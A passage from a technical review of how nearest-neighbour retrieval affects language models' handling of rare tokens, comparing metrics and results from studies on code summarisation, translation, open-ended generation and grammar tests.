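Retrieval looks harmful when measured by mean probability. Its average is a third of the base model's, and mixing it in lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25. But the mixture's log-loss is almost 3 nats per token better than the base model's. Log-loss can't be used to score retrieval on its own, because retrieval assigns zero probability to a correct token, which makes its log-loss infinite.

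The disagreement comes from how mixing works. If the base model gives the target token probability B and the neighbours give it R, mixing changes its log-probability by

ln(1 − λ + λR/B)

When the search misses the target, R is 0 and the change is ln(1 − λ). The largest possible drop is therefore −ln(1 − λ) nats, which is 0.29 for λ = 0.25 and 0.69 for λ = 0.5. The gain from a hit has no fixed limit because it grows as B shrinks. In the example, R is 2,000 times B at the second occurrence, and the gain is 6.2 nats, enough to offset 21 misses.

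If the average retrieval probability in a band is lower than the average base probability, mixing the two lowers the band's mean probability, but its log-loss could rise or fall. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that their averages don't correspond exactly to perplexity, though they expect similar trends.

A lower log-loss doesn't guarantee better writing, either. If the system always writes the most probable token, the base model gets the first occurrence right, since no other token can have a probability above 0.4. Retrieval lowers the right token's probability to 0.45, so another token could become more probable if most of the neighbours hold it. At the second occurrence, the right token's probability of 0.05 is almost certainly too low for it to be chosen. The mixture would then write the rare token correctly at most once, despite its much better log-loss.

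### Hit rate

The hit rate is the share of positions where the target token appears at least once among the neighbours. It helps explain results because a token the search misses always loses probability. But a hit doesn't guarantee a gain. In Nishida and colleagues' test text, the search found "FreeBSD" at 52% of the positions where it was the target, but retrieval gave it an average probability of only 0.03, compared with 0.32 from the base model.

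Hit rates also depend on k. Retrieving more neighbours can raise the hit rate but never lower it, even though the extra neighbours take weight from the others and may mostly hold the wrong token. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without k and the average retrieval probability.

The hit rate and the loss added by each miss determine how much the hits must gain for retrieval to break even. If 40% of positions are hits and λ is 0.25, misses raise the average loss in the band by 0.17 nats per token, so the hits must reduce the loss by an average of 0.43 nats each to offset them. If all the hits were alike, the neighbours' probability for the target would have to be about 3.2 times the base model's.

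### Counting rare words in generated text

Log-loss and hit rate apply when a model scores existing text. When a system writes its own text, researchers usually compare the output with a human-written reference. Ye and colleagues counted the correct tokens in Tram's summaries that had occurred 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 or 100 times in the training set. These appear to be exact frequencies, since the totals shrink as the frequency rises. If so, a token that occurred three or seven times wouldn't be in any of the groups.

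A count of correct rare tokens is hard to interpret without the total number of such tokens in the references. Tram correctly produced 307 tokens that had occurred once in the Java training set, which could be most of the such tokens in the references or a small fraction of them. The number of incorrect uses is also needed, because a system would get more rare tokens right by luck if it added rare words to every summary or wrote longer summaries.

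Gowda, Lignos and colleagues (2021), in *Macro-Average*, give formulas that cover both problems. For each word, they count its occurrences in the references and in the outputs. The number of matches in each text is the smaller of the two counts, so a system gets no extra credit for repeating a word. Then

recall = matches / occurrences in the references
precision = matches / occurrences in the outputs

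If the references contain "mutex" three times and a system writes it four times with two matches, its recall is 2/3 and its precision is 1/2. Researchers can calculate recall and precision for a frequency band by adding up each of these three counts over all words in the band before dividing.

Gowda and colleagues instead calculate F1, which combines precision and recall, for each word separately and then average over words. This macro-average gives "xylophone" as much influence as "the", and it can reveal differences that don't show up in BLEU. They compared two German-English translation systems, one trained on paired translations and one trained without them. The system trained without paired translations scored higher on BLEU (33.9 versus 32.7) but lower on the macro-average (33.6 versus 38.5). However, a word that occurs once in the references can only have a recall of 0 or 1, so results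 for individual rare words are very noisy. The macro-average also predicted human ratings of fluency and grammar poorly, since it only measures accuracy on single words.

None of these formulas account for word position. Hong and Baik, for instance, count a token as correct if it appears anywhere in both the output and the reference. If the reference is "converts octal to hex" and the system writes "converts hex to octal", every word matches, including both rarer ones, but the summary describes the opposite operation. Requiring the same position would be too strict, because one extra word at the beginning would make every word after it count as wrong. Matching short phrases is a compromise, and for rare words there may be few enough matches for a person to check.

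A model may also produce a correct rare word without relying on retrieval. In one of Hong and Baik's examples, a model without retrieval produced "ReadOnlyArray", which occurred only once in the training set. They attribute this to the name appearing in the code the model was reviewing. A system that summarizes code can also copy many rare names from its input, so researchers should count these names separately from the words it had to find elsewhere.

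### Choosing between two sentences

Several recent tests use minimal pairs, in which a model sees two nearly identical sentences and passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. Random guessing would be right half the time. One of White and Arase's pairs contrasts "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" with "This taxonomy alters this dealerships".

A model can pass such a test without predicting the rare word well, because both sentences can be extremely improbable. White and Arase generated 67,000 pairs in each of three frequency bands and tested models including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. From the most to the least frequent words, the average log-probability per word fell by 2.58, which makes each word about 13 times less likely. Yet the models without chat training, which had 76% to 79% accuracy in the highest band, were only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate in the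 lowest.

The average also covers very different kinds of knowledge. Accuracy fell most when the answer depended on the particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object, and held up best when a visible ending gave the answer. *LongTail-Swap* found a similar pattern. Its test of meaning swaps two rare words between sentences, as in "The boat is sleeping on the mat", and another test checks agreement between words. For models trained on 10 million words, accuracy dropped by 0.32 on the meaning test and 0.13 on the agreement test as words became rarer. A model can therefore do well on agreement for rare words and poorly on their meaning. Liu and Kim found that retrieval helps on grammar tests, but those tests involve choosing between sentences, so retrieval can still make predictions of the rare words themselves worse.

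Liu and Kim also warn about reporting improvements as a percentage of the remaining errors. In one of their high-frequency groups, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.88. This drop of four percentage points sounds much worse when reported as an error reduction of −50%.

Small samples make all these measures imprecise. With 100 independent rare tokens, a recall of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 39%. Algayres and colleagues kept the standard error of their scores below 0.02, but found that it could reach 0.2 on BLiMP, an older set of minimal pairs with few rare words. With an error that large, a model that is guessing could look competent.

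### A minimum reporting standard

Much of the necessary analysis is easy to run. Neubig, Dou and colleagues (2019), in *compare-mt*, released a free tool that compares systems' accuracy on chosen types of words and their log-likelihoods. A study that makes a claim about retrieval and rare tokens should report at least:

1. The unit and the corpus behind each frequency count, with thresholds given both as counts and per million. Where possible, this should include counts from the datastore and from the base model's training text, or the closest public substitute.
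2. The number of target tokens in every frequency band, including the common ones, and how many of them are distinct.
3. The log-loss of the base model and of the mixture in each band, along with overall perplexity, λ, k and the temperature.
4. The hit rate in each band, and the average change in log-loss when the search finds the target.
5. For generated text, the number of matches, occurrences in the references and occurrences in the outputs, with and without retrieval. Words that the system could have copied from its input should have their own row.
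6. Confidence intervals calculated by resampling whole documents, because one article can repeat the same rare name dozens of times.

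## Rare tokens in generated text

When a system writes its own text, a higher probability for a rare word matters only if the system then chooses that word. Tram's summaries of source code offer some evidence that retrieval can make this happen. Ye and colleagues counted the correct rare tokens in summaries written by Tram, by its base model and by Rencos, an earlier system that retrieves the single most similar piece of code. The Python columns refer to the second Python dataset:

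| Occurrences in training | Java, base model | Java, Rencos | Java, Tram | Python, base model | Python, Rencos | Python, Tram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 243 | 307 | 452 | 799 | 983 |
| 2 | 75 | 138 | 164 | 376 | 515 | 647 |
| 5 | 45 | 73 | 115 | 272 | 344 | 405 |
| 10 | 27 | 38 | 51 | 176 | 223 | 298 |
| 50 | 28 | 37 | 42 | 84 | 88 | 103 |
| 100 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 82 | 109 | 121 |

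Tram generated more correct tokens than the base model at every frequency, and its advantage was largest for the rarest tokens. For tokens that occurred once in training, it generated 2.4 times as many correctly on Java and 2.2 times as many on Python. For tokens that occurred 100 times, the ratios were 1.3 on Java and 1.5 on Python, but the Java ratio reflects a difference of only five tokens.

Tram's 307 correct once-seen tokens on Java make up 0.2% of the roughly 154,000 tokens in the test set, which has 8,714 summaries of about 18 tokens each. On Python, the share is just under 0.5%. Tram wrote one more correct once-seen token than the base model for every 48 Java summaries and every 41 Python summaries.

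The counts are also reported without the total number of once-seen tokens in the Java references, so recall can't be calculated. Tram would have raised recall from 32% to 77% if that total were 400, but only from 3% to 8% if it were 4,000.

Ye and colleagues also didn't count how often each system wrote the wrong rare token, and retrieval can put the wrong specific word in a summary. For a Python function that the human writer described as "a category structure", Tram wrote the same phrase, Rencos wrote "a post structure", and the base model wrote the vaguer "updates the structure". A count of correct tokens includes Tram's "category" but doesn't penalise Rencos for "post".

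### Retrieving whole examples instead

Rencos, which retrieves whole examples rather than individual tokens, achieved much of Tram's gain. For tokens seen once, its improvement over the base model was 65% of Tram's on both datasets. Ye and colleagues tested both the original Rencos, which uses an older kind of network, and a version rebuilt on Tram's base model, but they don't specify which produced these counts. If it was the original, the 65% may understate what whole-example retrieval can do.

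According to Ye and colleagues, Rencos uses the retrieved code but discards the summary that came with it. The network predicts each word from both the new code and the similar code, so any rare word has to come from the network's weights. Presumably the network learned to write that word when it summarised the similar code in training. If so, the base model had stored some of the rare words that it failed to write, but needed a better cue to produce them.

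RAG-Reviewer, a 2025 system by Hong and Baik, writes review comments on Java code, such as a request to close a file properly. For each new piece of code, it finds similar pieces among 134,239 training examples and adds them and their comments to the model's input. Hong and Baik fine-tuned five models to use this longer input and compared them with versions fine-tuned without retrieval.

Their limit for low-frequency tokens, 100 occurrences, equals about 29 per million in the training comments. Such tokens make up 88% of the distinct ones, and 73% of the comments contain at least one. The table gives the number of correct tokens without and with retrieval:

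| Model | At most 20 occurrences | Gain | At most 100 occurrences | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano T5 | 1,102 → 1,342 | 22% | 3,238 → 3,917 | 21% |
| CodeReviewer | 867 → 1,043 | 20% | 2,703 → 3,352 | 24% |
| CodeT5 | 975 → 1,018 | 4% | 3,080 → 3,247 | 5% |
| CodeT5+ | 1,142 → 1,229 | 8% | 3,489 → 3,856 | 11% |
| AUGER | 807 → 879 | 9% | 3,073 → 3,472 | 13% |

Every model improved, but the gains weren't concentrated among the rarest tokens, as they were in Tram. In four of the five models, retrieval helped less with tokens that occurred at most 20 times than with those that occurred 21 to 100 times. Hong and Baik don't report results separately for tokens seen only once, so the two studies can't be compared on those tokens, where Tram's advantage was greatest.

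Hong and Baik also don't report how many low-frequency tokens the test set contains, but their frequency table allows a rough estimate. It gives the number of distinct tokens in each frequency range, which implies that low-frequency tokens occur between 264,000 and 544,000 times in the training comments. The test set is an eighth as large, so it should contain roughly 33,000 to 68,000 occurrences. Recall for Tufano T5 would then be between 5% and 10% without retrieval and between 6% and 12% with it, so the 21% gain amounts to one or two percentage points.

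Retrieval improved the comments in general, so the gains on rare tokens may just be part of that overall improvement. CodeT5's BLEU score rose by 31%, from 9.91 to 12.98, while its count of correct low-frequency tokens rose by only 5%. The paper doesn't give counts of correct common tokens, which would show whether rare tokens gained more.

Retrieval may not explain one correct suggestion that Hong and Baik discuss. RAG-Reviewer suggested "try-with-resources", a Java construct that closes files automatically, and they point out that the phrase appears in the retrieved examples ranked 10th, 16th and 20th. But those examples may not have been in the model's input, which was limited to 512 tokens and had room for fewer than two retrieved examples of average length beside the new code. The phrase also appeared 279 times in the training data.

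### When more examples make the output worse

More examples helped RAG-Reviewer. With CodeT5, the share of comments that exactly matched the human-written one rose from 1.39% with no examples to 2.56% with one and 2.90% with eight. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When More Retrieval Hurts*, found the opposite. They gave retrieved comments to Llama 3.1, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. These are the BLEU scores on the same Java dataset and on another that covers nine programming languages:

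| Comments in the prompt | Java | Nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 5.84 |
| Random | 10.88 | 11.29 |
| Best match | 12.96 | 12.32 |
| Three best matches | 11.74 | 11.76 |
| Five best matches | 10.80 | 10.81 |

Meng and colleagues suggest that several comments can repeat each other or point the model towards different problems in the code. Differences in method could also explain the conflict between the two studies. Hong and Baik trained their models to use the examples and included the code each comment referred to, while Meng and colleagues gave only the comments to a model without that training. A model trained on retrieved examples can learn which ones to ignore.

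Random comments produced 73% of the best improvement on Java and 84% on the other dataset, even though they had nothing to do with the code. Without an example, the model tended to describe what the code did, but a single comment of any kind showed it that reviewers write short criticisms.

Retrieval also improved human ratings. Two experienced developers rated 100 outputs from each dataset. Adding relevant comments to the prompt raised the number of useful reviews from 15 to 55 on Java and from 12 to 45 on the other dataset. After Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the model, retrieval raised the number only from 59 to 64 and from 56 to 68. This fits the idea that retrieval mainly showed the untuned model what a review looks like.

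Meng and colleagues didn't count rare tokens, but their condition with random examples would be a useful control for studies that do. A random comment will seldom contain the rare word that belongs in a particular review. If random examples raised the number of correct rare words almost as much as relevant examples did, the benefit would come from a better style of writing rather than from finding the right word.

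### Whether every token needs a lookup

The results from Rencos and RAG-Reviewer suggest that a system can write more rare words correctly without searching at every token. A separate lookup at each token may still help, since Tram got 64 more once-seen tokens right than Rencos on Java and 184 more on Python. The lookup also provides an exact trace to stored examples, which a model that reads retrieved examples as input does not.

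In *Towards Faster k-Nearest-Neighbor Machine Translation*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that 67% to 84% of translated tokens stayed the same after retrieval. They trained a small network to predict when to skip the search, which cut retrieval overhead by up to 53% with a slight loss of quality. It remains unclear whether skipping searches harms rare words, because a network could skip the few searches that would have supplied a rare term and the average quality score would barely change.

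### Specialist words in translation

The best evidence on rare words in generated text comes from translation, where researchers have measured recall and compared retrieval with ordinary training on the same text. In *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation is Meta-Optimizer on Output Projection Layer*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted a German-English model trained for news to software documentation, law, medicine, the Koran and a collection of talks, either by building a datastore for each domain or by training the model further.

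Their theoretical argument is that a lookup resembles a small training step on the model's last layer. That layer scores each token by multiplying the token's row of numbers with the context vector h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If one leaves out the softmax in both the base model and the retrieval distribution, the mixed prediction becomes

(1 − λ)Wh + (λ/T) × [e₁(k₁·h) + e₂(k₂·h) + …]

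where W is the matrix of rows, kᵢ is the key of the i-th neighbour, and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of that neighbour's token. Each neighbour therefore has the same effect as adding (λ/T)kᵢ to the row for its token.

A real training step on that neighbour would add η(1 − pᵢ)kᵢ to the same row, where η is the learning rate and pᵢ is the probability the model already gives the token. Both changes have the same direction, but the training change is smaller when the model already predicts the token well, while the lookup's change does not depend on pᵢ. Training also lowers the scores of competing tokens.

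Leaving out the softmax is a large simplification, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the result for the full calculation. They tested it by training the last layer on the retrieved neighbours at each step. Averaged over the five domains, the lookup raised the target token's probability by 0.082 above the base model's, and the result differed from the trained layer's probability by only 0.014. Differences in opposite directions partly cancel in these averages, so 0.014 somewhat understates how far the two differed.

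If this argument is right, further training should help more than retrieval with rare specialist terms that the base model represents badly. Training can improve the context vectors of these terms, while retrieval has to search with the vectors as they are.

To test this, Gao and colleagues selected words at least five times as frequent in the domain's training text as in general text. They ranked these words by frequency within the domain. The table shows recall for the rarest 80% of them:

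| Domain | Base model | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Adaptive retrieval with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50.1% | 63.8% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Law | 49.2% | 63.6% | 69.5% | 67.4% |
| Medicine | 61.8% | 71.7% | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| Koran | 0.1% | 23.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |
| Talks | 52.2% | 54.7% | 63.1% | 62.3% |

In every domain, retrieval recovered more of the rare specialist words than the base model but fewer than fine-tuning. The gap between retrieval and fine-tuning averaged 6.7 percentage points for these words, but was only 2.0 points for the most frequent 1% of specialist words. The paper's main finding, that fine-tuning recalls rare domain words better, is compatible with the claim that retrieval helps with them, because that claim compares retrieval with the base model.

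Unlike Tram's counts, these results have a denominator, of between 1,497 and 4,339 word occurrences per row. Gao and colleagues also report precision for specialist words of all frequencies combined. With retrieval, it rose in four of the five domains, for example from 63.4% to 69.9% in software, but fell from 79.8% to 77.6% in talks. The higher recall therefore can't come simply from using more specialist words indiscriminately. The main weakness is that the study ranks words without giving their counts, so its "rare" words may be much more common than tokens seen once.

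The search explains part of the gap because it misses rare words more often. Gao and colleagues counted a word as missed if any of its subword tokens was absent from the retrieved neighbours. In software texts, the system missed 8.3% of the most frequent specialist words and 20.6% of the rarest. In the Koran translations, these figures were 7.8% and 32.9%.

Gao and colleagues improved the context vectors with adapters, small trainable layers with about 6% as many parameters as the whole model. They combined these with adaptive retrieval, which sets the mixing weight and the number of neighbours separately for each token. The miss rate for the rarest software words fell from 20.6% to 15.4%, and recall came close to that of fine-tuning. It's unclear how much of this improvement came from better retrieval, because adapters also improve the base model's predictions and the study doesn't report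 recall for adapters alone.

Retrieval with a fixed mixing weight was also risky when the text didn't suit the datastore. Gao and colleagues tested each domain's system on the other four domains. The base model averaged 35.36 BLEU, fine-tuned models 22.84, and fixed-weight retrieval, with λ set at 0.5 to 0.8, 17.79. Adaptive retrieval averaged 31.69, so much of the drop came from giving the retrieved neighbours too much weight.

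A larger store of examples can help when a language has little translated text. Stap and Monz (2023), in *Multilingual k-Nearest-Neighbor Machine Translation*, combined examples from several source languages in one datastore and gained up to 3.6 BLEU for low-resource languages. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, reports that a datastore from a different, better-resourced language worked better than a small one in the language itself. These scores cover all words, so they don't show whether rare ones benefited.

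Developers can also supply specialist words directly in a large language model's prompt. *Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation* (2025) compares prompts containing similar translated sentences with prompts listing important terms and their translations. A term list explicitly identifies the words that matter, but someone has to compile the bilingual dictionary first.

### Longer texts

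Code summaries and translations are short, and the input largely determines what they should contain. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* tested a less constrained task, in which models received the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 WikiText-103 passages and wrote the next 150. The two systems tested were GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) with retrieval added, and TRIME, which had learned to use retrieval during training.

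| Measure | GPT-2 small, without → with retrieval | TRIME, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on existing text (lower is better) | 14.8 → 12.6 | 17.0 → 15.5 |
| MAUVE, similarity to human writing overall (higher is better) | 0.773 → 0.793 | 0.889 → 0.885 |
| Perplexity of the new text according to GPT-3 (lower is better) | 13.1 → 14.8 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Match with names in the original passage, F1 (higher is better) | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.09 → 0.08 |

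Retrieval made both systems better at predicting existing text, but it didn't consistently improve the text they generated. Two other ways of choosing words from GPT-2's probabilities gave the same result. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of texts and preferred the base model's version 51% of the time. They found 37% of the choices difficult, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs. Both systems made serious mistakes. In one text generated with retrieval, a northbound road curved both northeast and northwest.

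The comparison of names is this study's closest measure of rare words, since many names are rare. It is only weak evidence, because a passage can reasonably continue in many ways, each with different names. Scores of 0.14 or below suggest that the generated texts usually continued differently from the original.

One explanation in the study is that retrieval improves only a minority of predictions. Over a long text, slightly worse choices at the other positions can cancel the large improvements at a few. The systems' use of nucleus sampling may also contribute. They kept the most likely tokens until their probabilities added up to 0.8 and discarded the rest, so a rare token could become far more probable and still be discarded.

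The other explanation is that retrieval gets less reliable as the text grows, because the query comes from the system's own writing, which can drift away from anything in the datastore. As the texts got longer, the retrieval distribution spread over more tokens faster than the base model's did, and the two distributions diverged further. The researchers suspect that retrieval also makes mistakes harder to recover from, because an odd sentence can lead the search to passages that make more odd sentences likely, but they didn't test this directly. The spreading shows that the retrieved neighbours supported a wider range of next tokens, which would be reasonable in an unfamiliar context and doesn't by itself prove that the neighbours made the text worse.

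The study used small models that produced poor text even without retrieval, and it covered only Wikipedia. It also kept the mixing weight that worked best for perplexity. A lower weight, or one that rises only when nearly all the retrieved neighbours have the same next token, might work better for generating text.

### Recall and reasoning

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025) tested retrieval on 20 tasks, using three larger models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datastores. One datastore held 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks.

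The Wikipedia-based datastore lowered Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.63 to 9.74, but most of this gain depended on near-copies. After Geng and colleagues removed test documents that shared any run of eight tokens with the datastore, retrieval lowered Llama 2's perplexity only from 13.63 to 13.45 and raised Mistral's slightly, from 12.58 to 12.72.

Nine of the tasks are called memory-intensive because a model can solve them by matching patterns. One example is deciding whether a film review is positive. The Wikipedia-based datastore improved 18 of the 27 combinations of task and model, and worsened 5. The average gain over all 27 was only 0.2 percentage points. On the other 11 tasks, which require some reasoning, the same datastore lowered scores in 27 of 33 combinations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 14.8% to 12.1%.

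Even some of the successes had little to do with relevant knowledge. Llama 2 wrongly judged a review that called a film "humorous, artsy, and even cute" to be negative, and searching the mathematics textbooks corrected the answer. One retrieved passage explained how the scores in a dataset were coded, and the word that followed it happened to be "positive". Geng and colleagues call the success coincidental because the retrieved passages weren't relevant to the review.

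Geng and colleagues then made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on combining facts from different passages. Better retrieval would help, but the systems still got more than half of the questions wrong even when the correct answer had been retrieved. Other neighbours can outweigh the correct one, and a mixing weight of 0.1 is often too small to change which token the base model ranks highest.

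The examples of failure show how retrieval can work against rare names. Asked whether the model Annie Morton or the photographer Terry Richardson was older, the base model correctly answered "Terry Richardson". With retrieval, the system answered "Terry Gilliam", because after it wrote "Terry", the search found passages about the film director in which the next token was "Gilliam". In another case, the correct answer was the B-17 bomber, but retrieved passages about the B-25 led the system to name that aircraft instead. Geng and colleagues conclude that the lookup tends to favour names that are frequent in the datastore, but they give only selected cases and don't measure how often this happens.

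## Rare tokens when the model scores existing text

Scoring existing text gives a finer measure than counting words in generated text, because every position has a known target token whose probability is informative even when the system would have written something else. Nishida and colleagues measured these probabilities for rare target tokens and found that retrieval usually lowers them. Liu and Kim used pairs of sentences containing rare words and found that retrieval helps models give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Both studies used GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, so the choice of base model doesn't explain the conflict.

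### Lower probabilities for most of the vocabulary

Nishida and colleagues built their datastore from WikiText-103. OpenAI had left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data, so the stored articles were new to the base model.

The standard test articles share much of their vocabulary with the training articles, so Nishida and colleagues made a new split with more rare tokens. They ranked articles by the share of their one- to four-token sequences that occurred only once in the corpus. They set aside the highest-ranked articles, divided them at random into validation and test sets, and built the datastore from the rest. Retrieval lowered perplexity on both versions of the test text:

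| Test text | Base model | With retrieval | Drop in log-loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 14.37 | 10.74 | 0.29 nats |
| New split | 17.30 | 15.68 | 0.10 nats |

The benefit was only a third as large on the new split. Nishida and colleagues suggest that the additional rare tokens limited the benefit. But choosing articles full of unique phrases also excludes the articles that most resemble the datastore, which would make retrieval less useful for common tokens too.

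They then grouped the target tokens of the new test set by how often each occurs in the datastore. For tokens with up to about 100,000 occurrences, the average retrieval probability was lower than the base model's, and the gap was widest below 1,000. For more common tokens, retrieval was as good or better.

The losing range therefore includes much more than rare tokens. In a datastore of 117 million tokens, at most 1,167 different tokens can occur more than 100,000 times, so about 98% of GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary falls below the crossover. Nishida and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted tokens by frequency in OpenWebText, the stand-in for GPT-2's training data, and when they used two smaller versions of GPT-2.

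For the rarest third of the vocabulary, the retrieval probability stayed below the base model's at every k tested, from 2 to 1,024, and raising the temperature widened the gap. The main results use a temperature of 10, chosen because it gave the best overall perplexity. Overall perplexity depends mostly on common tokens, so the main results probably show a wider gap than they would at a temperature chosen for rare tokens.

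Four of their cases show how the averages arise. The fifth column is the average retrieval probability at the positions where the search found the target, calculated by dividing the overall average by the hit rate.

| Target token | Occurrences in datastore | Hit rate | Average retrieval probability | Same, when found | Average base probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 60.0% | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.518 |
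| FreeBSD | 6 | 52.0% | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.320 |
| recommendation | 966 | 57.1% | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.309 |
| song | 67,141 | 98.9% | 0.525 | 0.531 | 0.421 |

Mixing with λ = 0.25 lowers the average probability of "FreeBSD" from 0.320 to 0.247 and raises that of "song" from 0.421 to 0.447. The printed example for "song" describes the pop group Perfume and breaks off after "have performed the", and its three closest neighbours all store "song". The example for "FreeBSD" breaks off after "Although for legal reasons", and its closest neighbours store "the", "Perl" and "a".

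That passage also begins with the word "FreeBSD", so the base model could copy it from a few lines earlier. It can probably do this often. A hit rate of exactly 52.0% requires at least 25 positions, so the word occurs at least 25 times in a test text of 290,000 tokens, compared with 6 times in a datastore 400 times as large. Most of these occurrences must be repeats within one article or a few. Each repeat is easy for the base model to predict, while the search has to find one of six entries from other articles.

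The averages combine first mentions with repeats, so they may understate how much retrieval helps when a rare word first appears. Scoring first mentions and repeats separately would show whether they do.

Nishida and colleagues also sorted the predictions by how rare the preceding words were. The retrieval and base probabilities followed similar trends across all context frequencies, so they found no special benefit from retrieval after rare phrases either. This weakens the original argument for retrieval, because Khandelwal and colleagues chose their examples of rare patterns from cases where retrieval was already known to have done well.

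### Four possible causes

The search often misses rare targets. With k = 1,024, the hit rate was close to 100% for tokens with at least 100,000 entries but below 50% for those with fewer than 10. With k = 16, it was below 50% for tokens with fewer than 10,000. A missed target gets a retrieval probability of zero, which lowers the average.

Misses can't fully explain this. With k = 1,024, the search found tokens with between 10 and 100,000 entries at least half the time, yet retrieval still did worse than the base model on average. Even when the target is among the neighbours, other tokens often get more weight. When the search found "recommendation", for example, the neighbours gave it an average probability of only 0.028.

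The rarest tokens have too few entries to outweigh other tokens by count. "FreeBSD" has six entries, so it can hold at most 6 of the 1,024 neighbours. When found, it averaged 0.056 of the total weight, so its entries had at least nine times the weight of an average neighbour, but other tokens still received more than 94%.

The second proposed cause is that the keys of rare tokens are scattered. For each token, Nishida and colleagues averaged all its keys and measured each key's distance from that average. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. This ratio was higher for rare tokens, which they interpret as a sparser distribution.

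This ratio is a questionable measure of sparsity. It describes how unequal the keys' distances from their average are, so keys that are all equally far from it score zero even if they are very far apart. A token with two entries always scores zero, because both keys are the same distance from the midpoint. The average distance between a query and the nearest key holding the right token would more directly measure how hard the token is to find.

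Third, Nishida and colleagues found that for tokens with fewer than 10 entries, the closest other entry to each stored key usually held a different token. This is unavoidable when a token has only one entry, and a different token may also be a reasonable continuation, as with "sin" and "cos". Even so, the finding explains why a search can reach the right region of the datastore and return the wrong word.

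The fourth cause is compression, which introduces larger errors into the keys of rare tokens. On average, retrieval did better than the base model where the error was small and worse where it was large. Across token types, the correlation between the error and the gain in probability from retrieval was −0.20, or −0.16 when calculated from ranks.

These correlations are weak. A value of −0.20 means that compression error accounts for about 4% of the variation in gains. Rare tokens have lower hit rates and fewer entries as well as larger errors, so the correlation might exist even if compression did no harm. To measure the effect of compression, researchers would have to repeat the search with uncompressed keys and see whether results for rare tokens improved.

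The closest experiment to this one is the word-by-word comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which approximate neighbours did better on longer words, which tend to be less common. But they left out words that occurred fewer than 10 times in their evaluation text, or roughly 30 times per million. The newer study's limit is about 9 per million, so their comparison excluded nearly all the tokens in question. Their datastore was also the base model's own training text, so approximation may not help in the same way with articles the base model has never processed.

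### What the averages may hide

Nishida and colleagues note that they compared arithmetic means of probabilities, whereas perplexity corresponds to a geometric mean. The two can disagree when retrieval greatly raises the probability of a few tokens to which the base model assigns almost none.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, give examples of this kind from WikiText-103:

| Target token | Retrieval probability | Base probability | Mixture with λ = 0.25 |
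|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobi, in a list of actors | 0.0939 | 0.0012 | 0.0244 |
| 1906, the launch year of a battleship | 0.4062 | 0.0157 | 0.1133 |
| on, before "the television series" | 0.0807 | 0.4551 | 0.3615 |
| C, after "'A', 'B' and" | 0.1076 | 0.6304 | 0.4997 |

Retrieval makes "Jacobi" about 20 times as likely and "on" about a fifth less likely. Across these two words, the mean probability falls, but the log-loss improves by about 1.4 nats per token. Names and dates gain probability here and ordinary words lose it, which is the reverse of the pattern in the frequency study. Cao and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a point, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

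*You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) measured perplexity on WikiText-103 for each part of speech. Retrieval lowered perplexity in every category, and it helped most in the six that the base model predicted worst: adjectives, adverbs, nouns, numbers, proper nouns and verbs. For adjectives, perplexity fell by 16.3% from 105.37. Most rare words belong to these six categories, but so do many common words like "new" and "said", and the gains could have come entirely from those.

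Nobody appears to have published the log-loss of rare target tokens with and without retrieval. Nishida and colleagues showed that retrieval lowers the mean probability of rare tokens, but not whether it also raises their perplexity. They have released their code and data, so checking this would mostly require averaging logarithms instead of probabilities.

In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, retrieval lowered the probability of 58% of target tokens. Nishida and colleagues explain this by saying that these are mainly low-frequency tokens, which also goes too far. If token frequency were inversely proportional to rank, a common approximation, tokens with at most 1,000 occurrences would make up about 14% of their datastore, too few to account for most of the 58%. The explanation could hold only if "low-frequency" included fairly common tokens, perhaps up to the crossover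 at 100,000 occurrences.

### Grammar tests with rare words

Liu and Kim asked whether retrieval makes a model's grammar less dependent on familiar words. They took minimal pairs from three existing test collections, covering subject–verb agreement, questions with words such as "who" and "what", and agreement in sentences with relative clauses.

The study tested GPT-2 XL and its own 124-million-parameter model, trained on 50 million words meant to resemble what a young child hears. About 30% of this text is speech recorded around children, and 61% is film and television subtitles.

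They sorted the items by the average frequency of their content words, with the limits of 1,000 and 10,000 described earlier. The table gives accuracy without and with retrieval:

| Grammar tested | Word frequency | Child-speech model | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | High | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
| | Low | 0.60 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| Questions | High | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
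| | Low | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| Relative clauses | High | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.89 → 0.95 |
| | Low | 0.48 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.70 |

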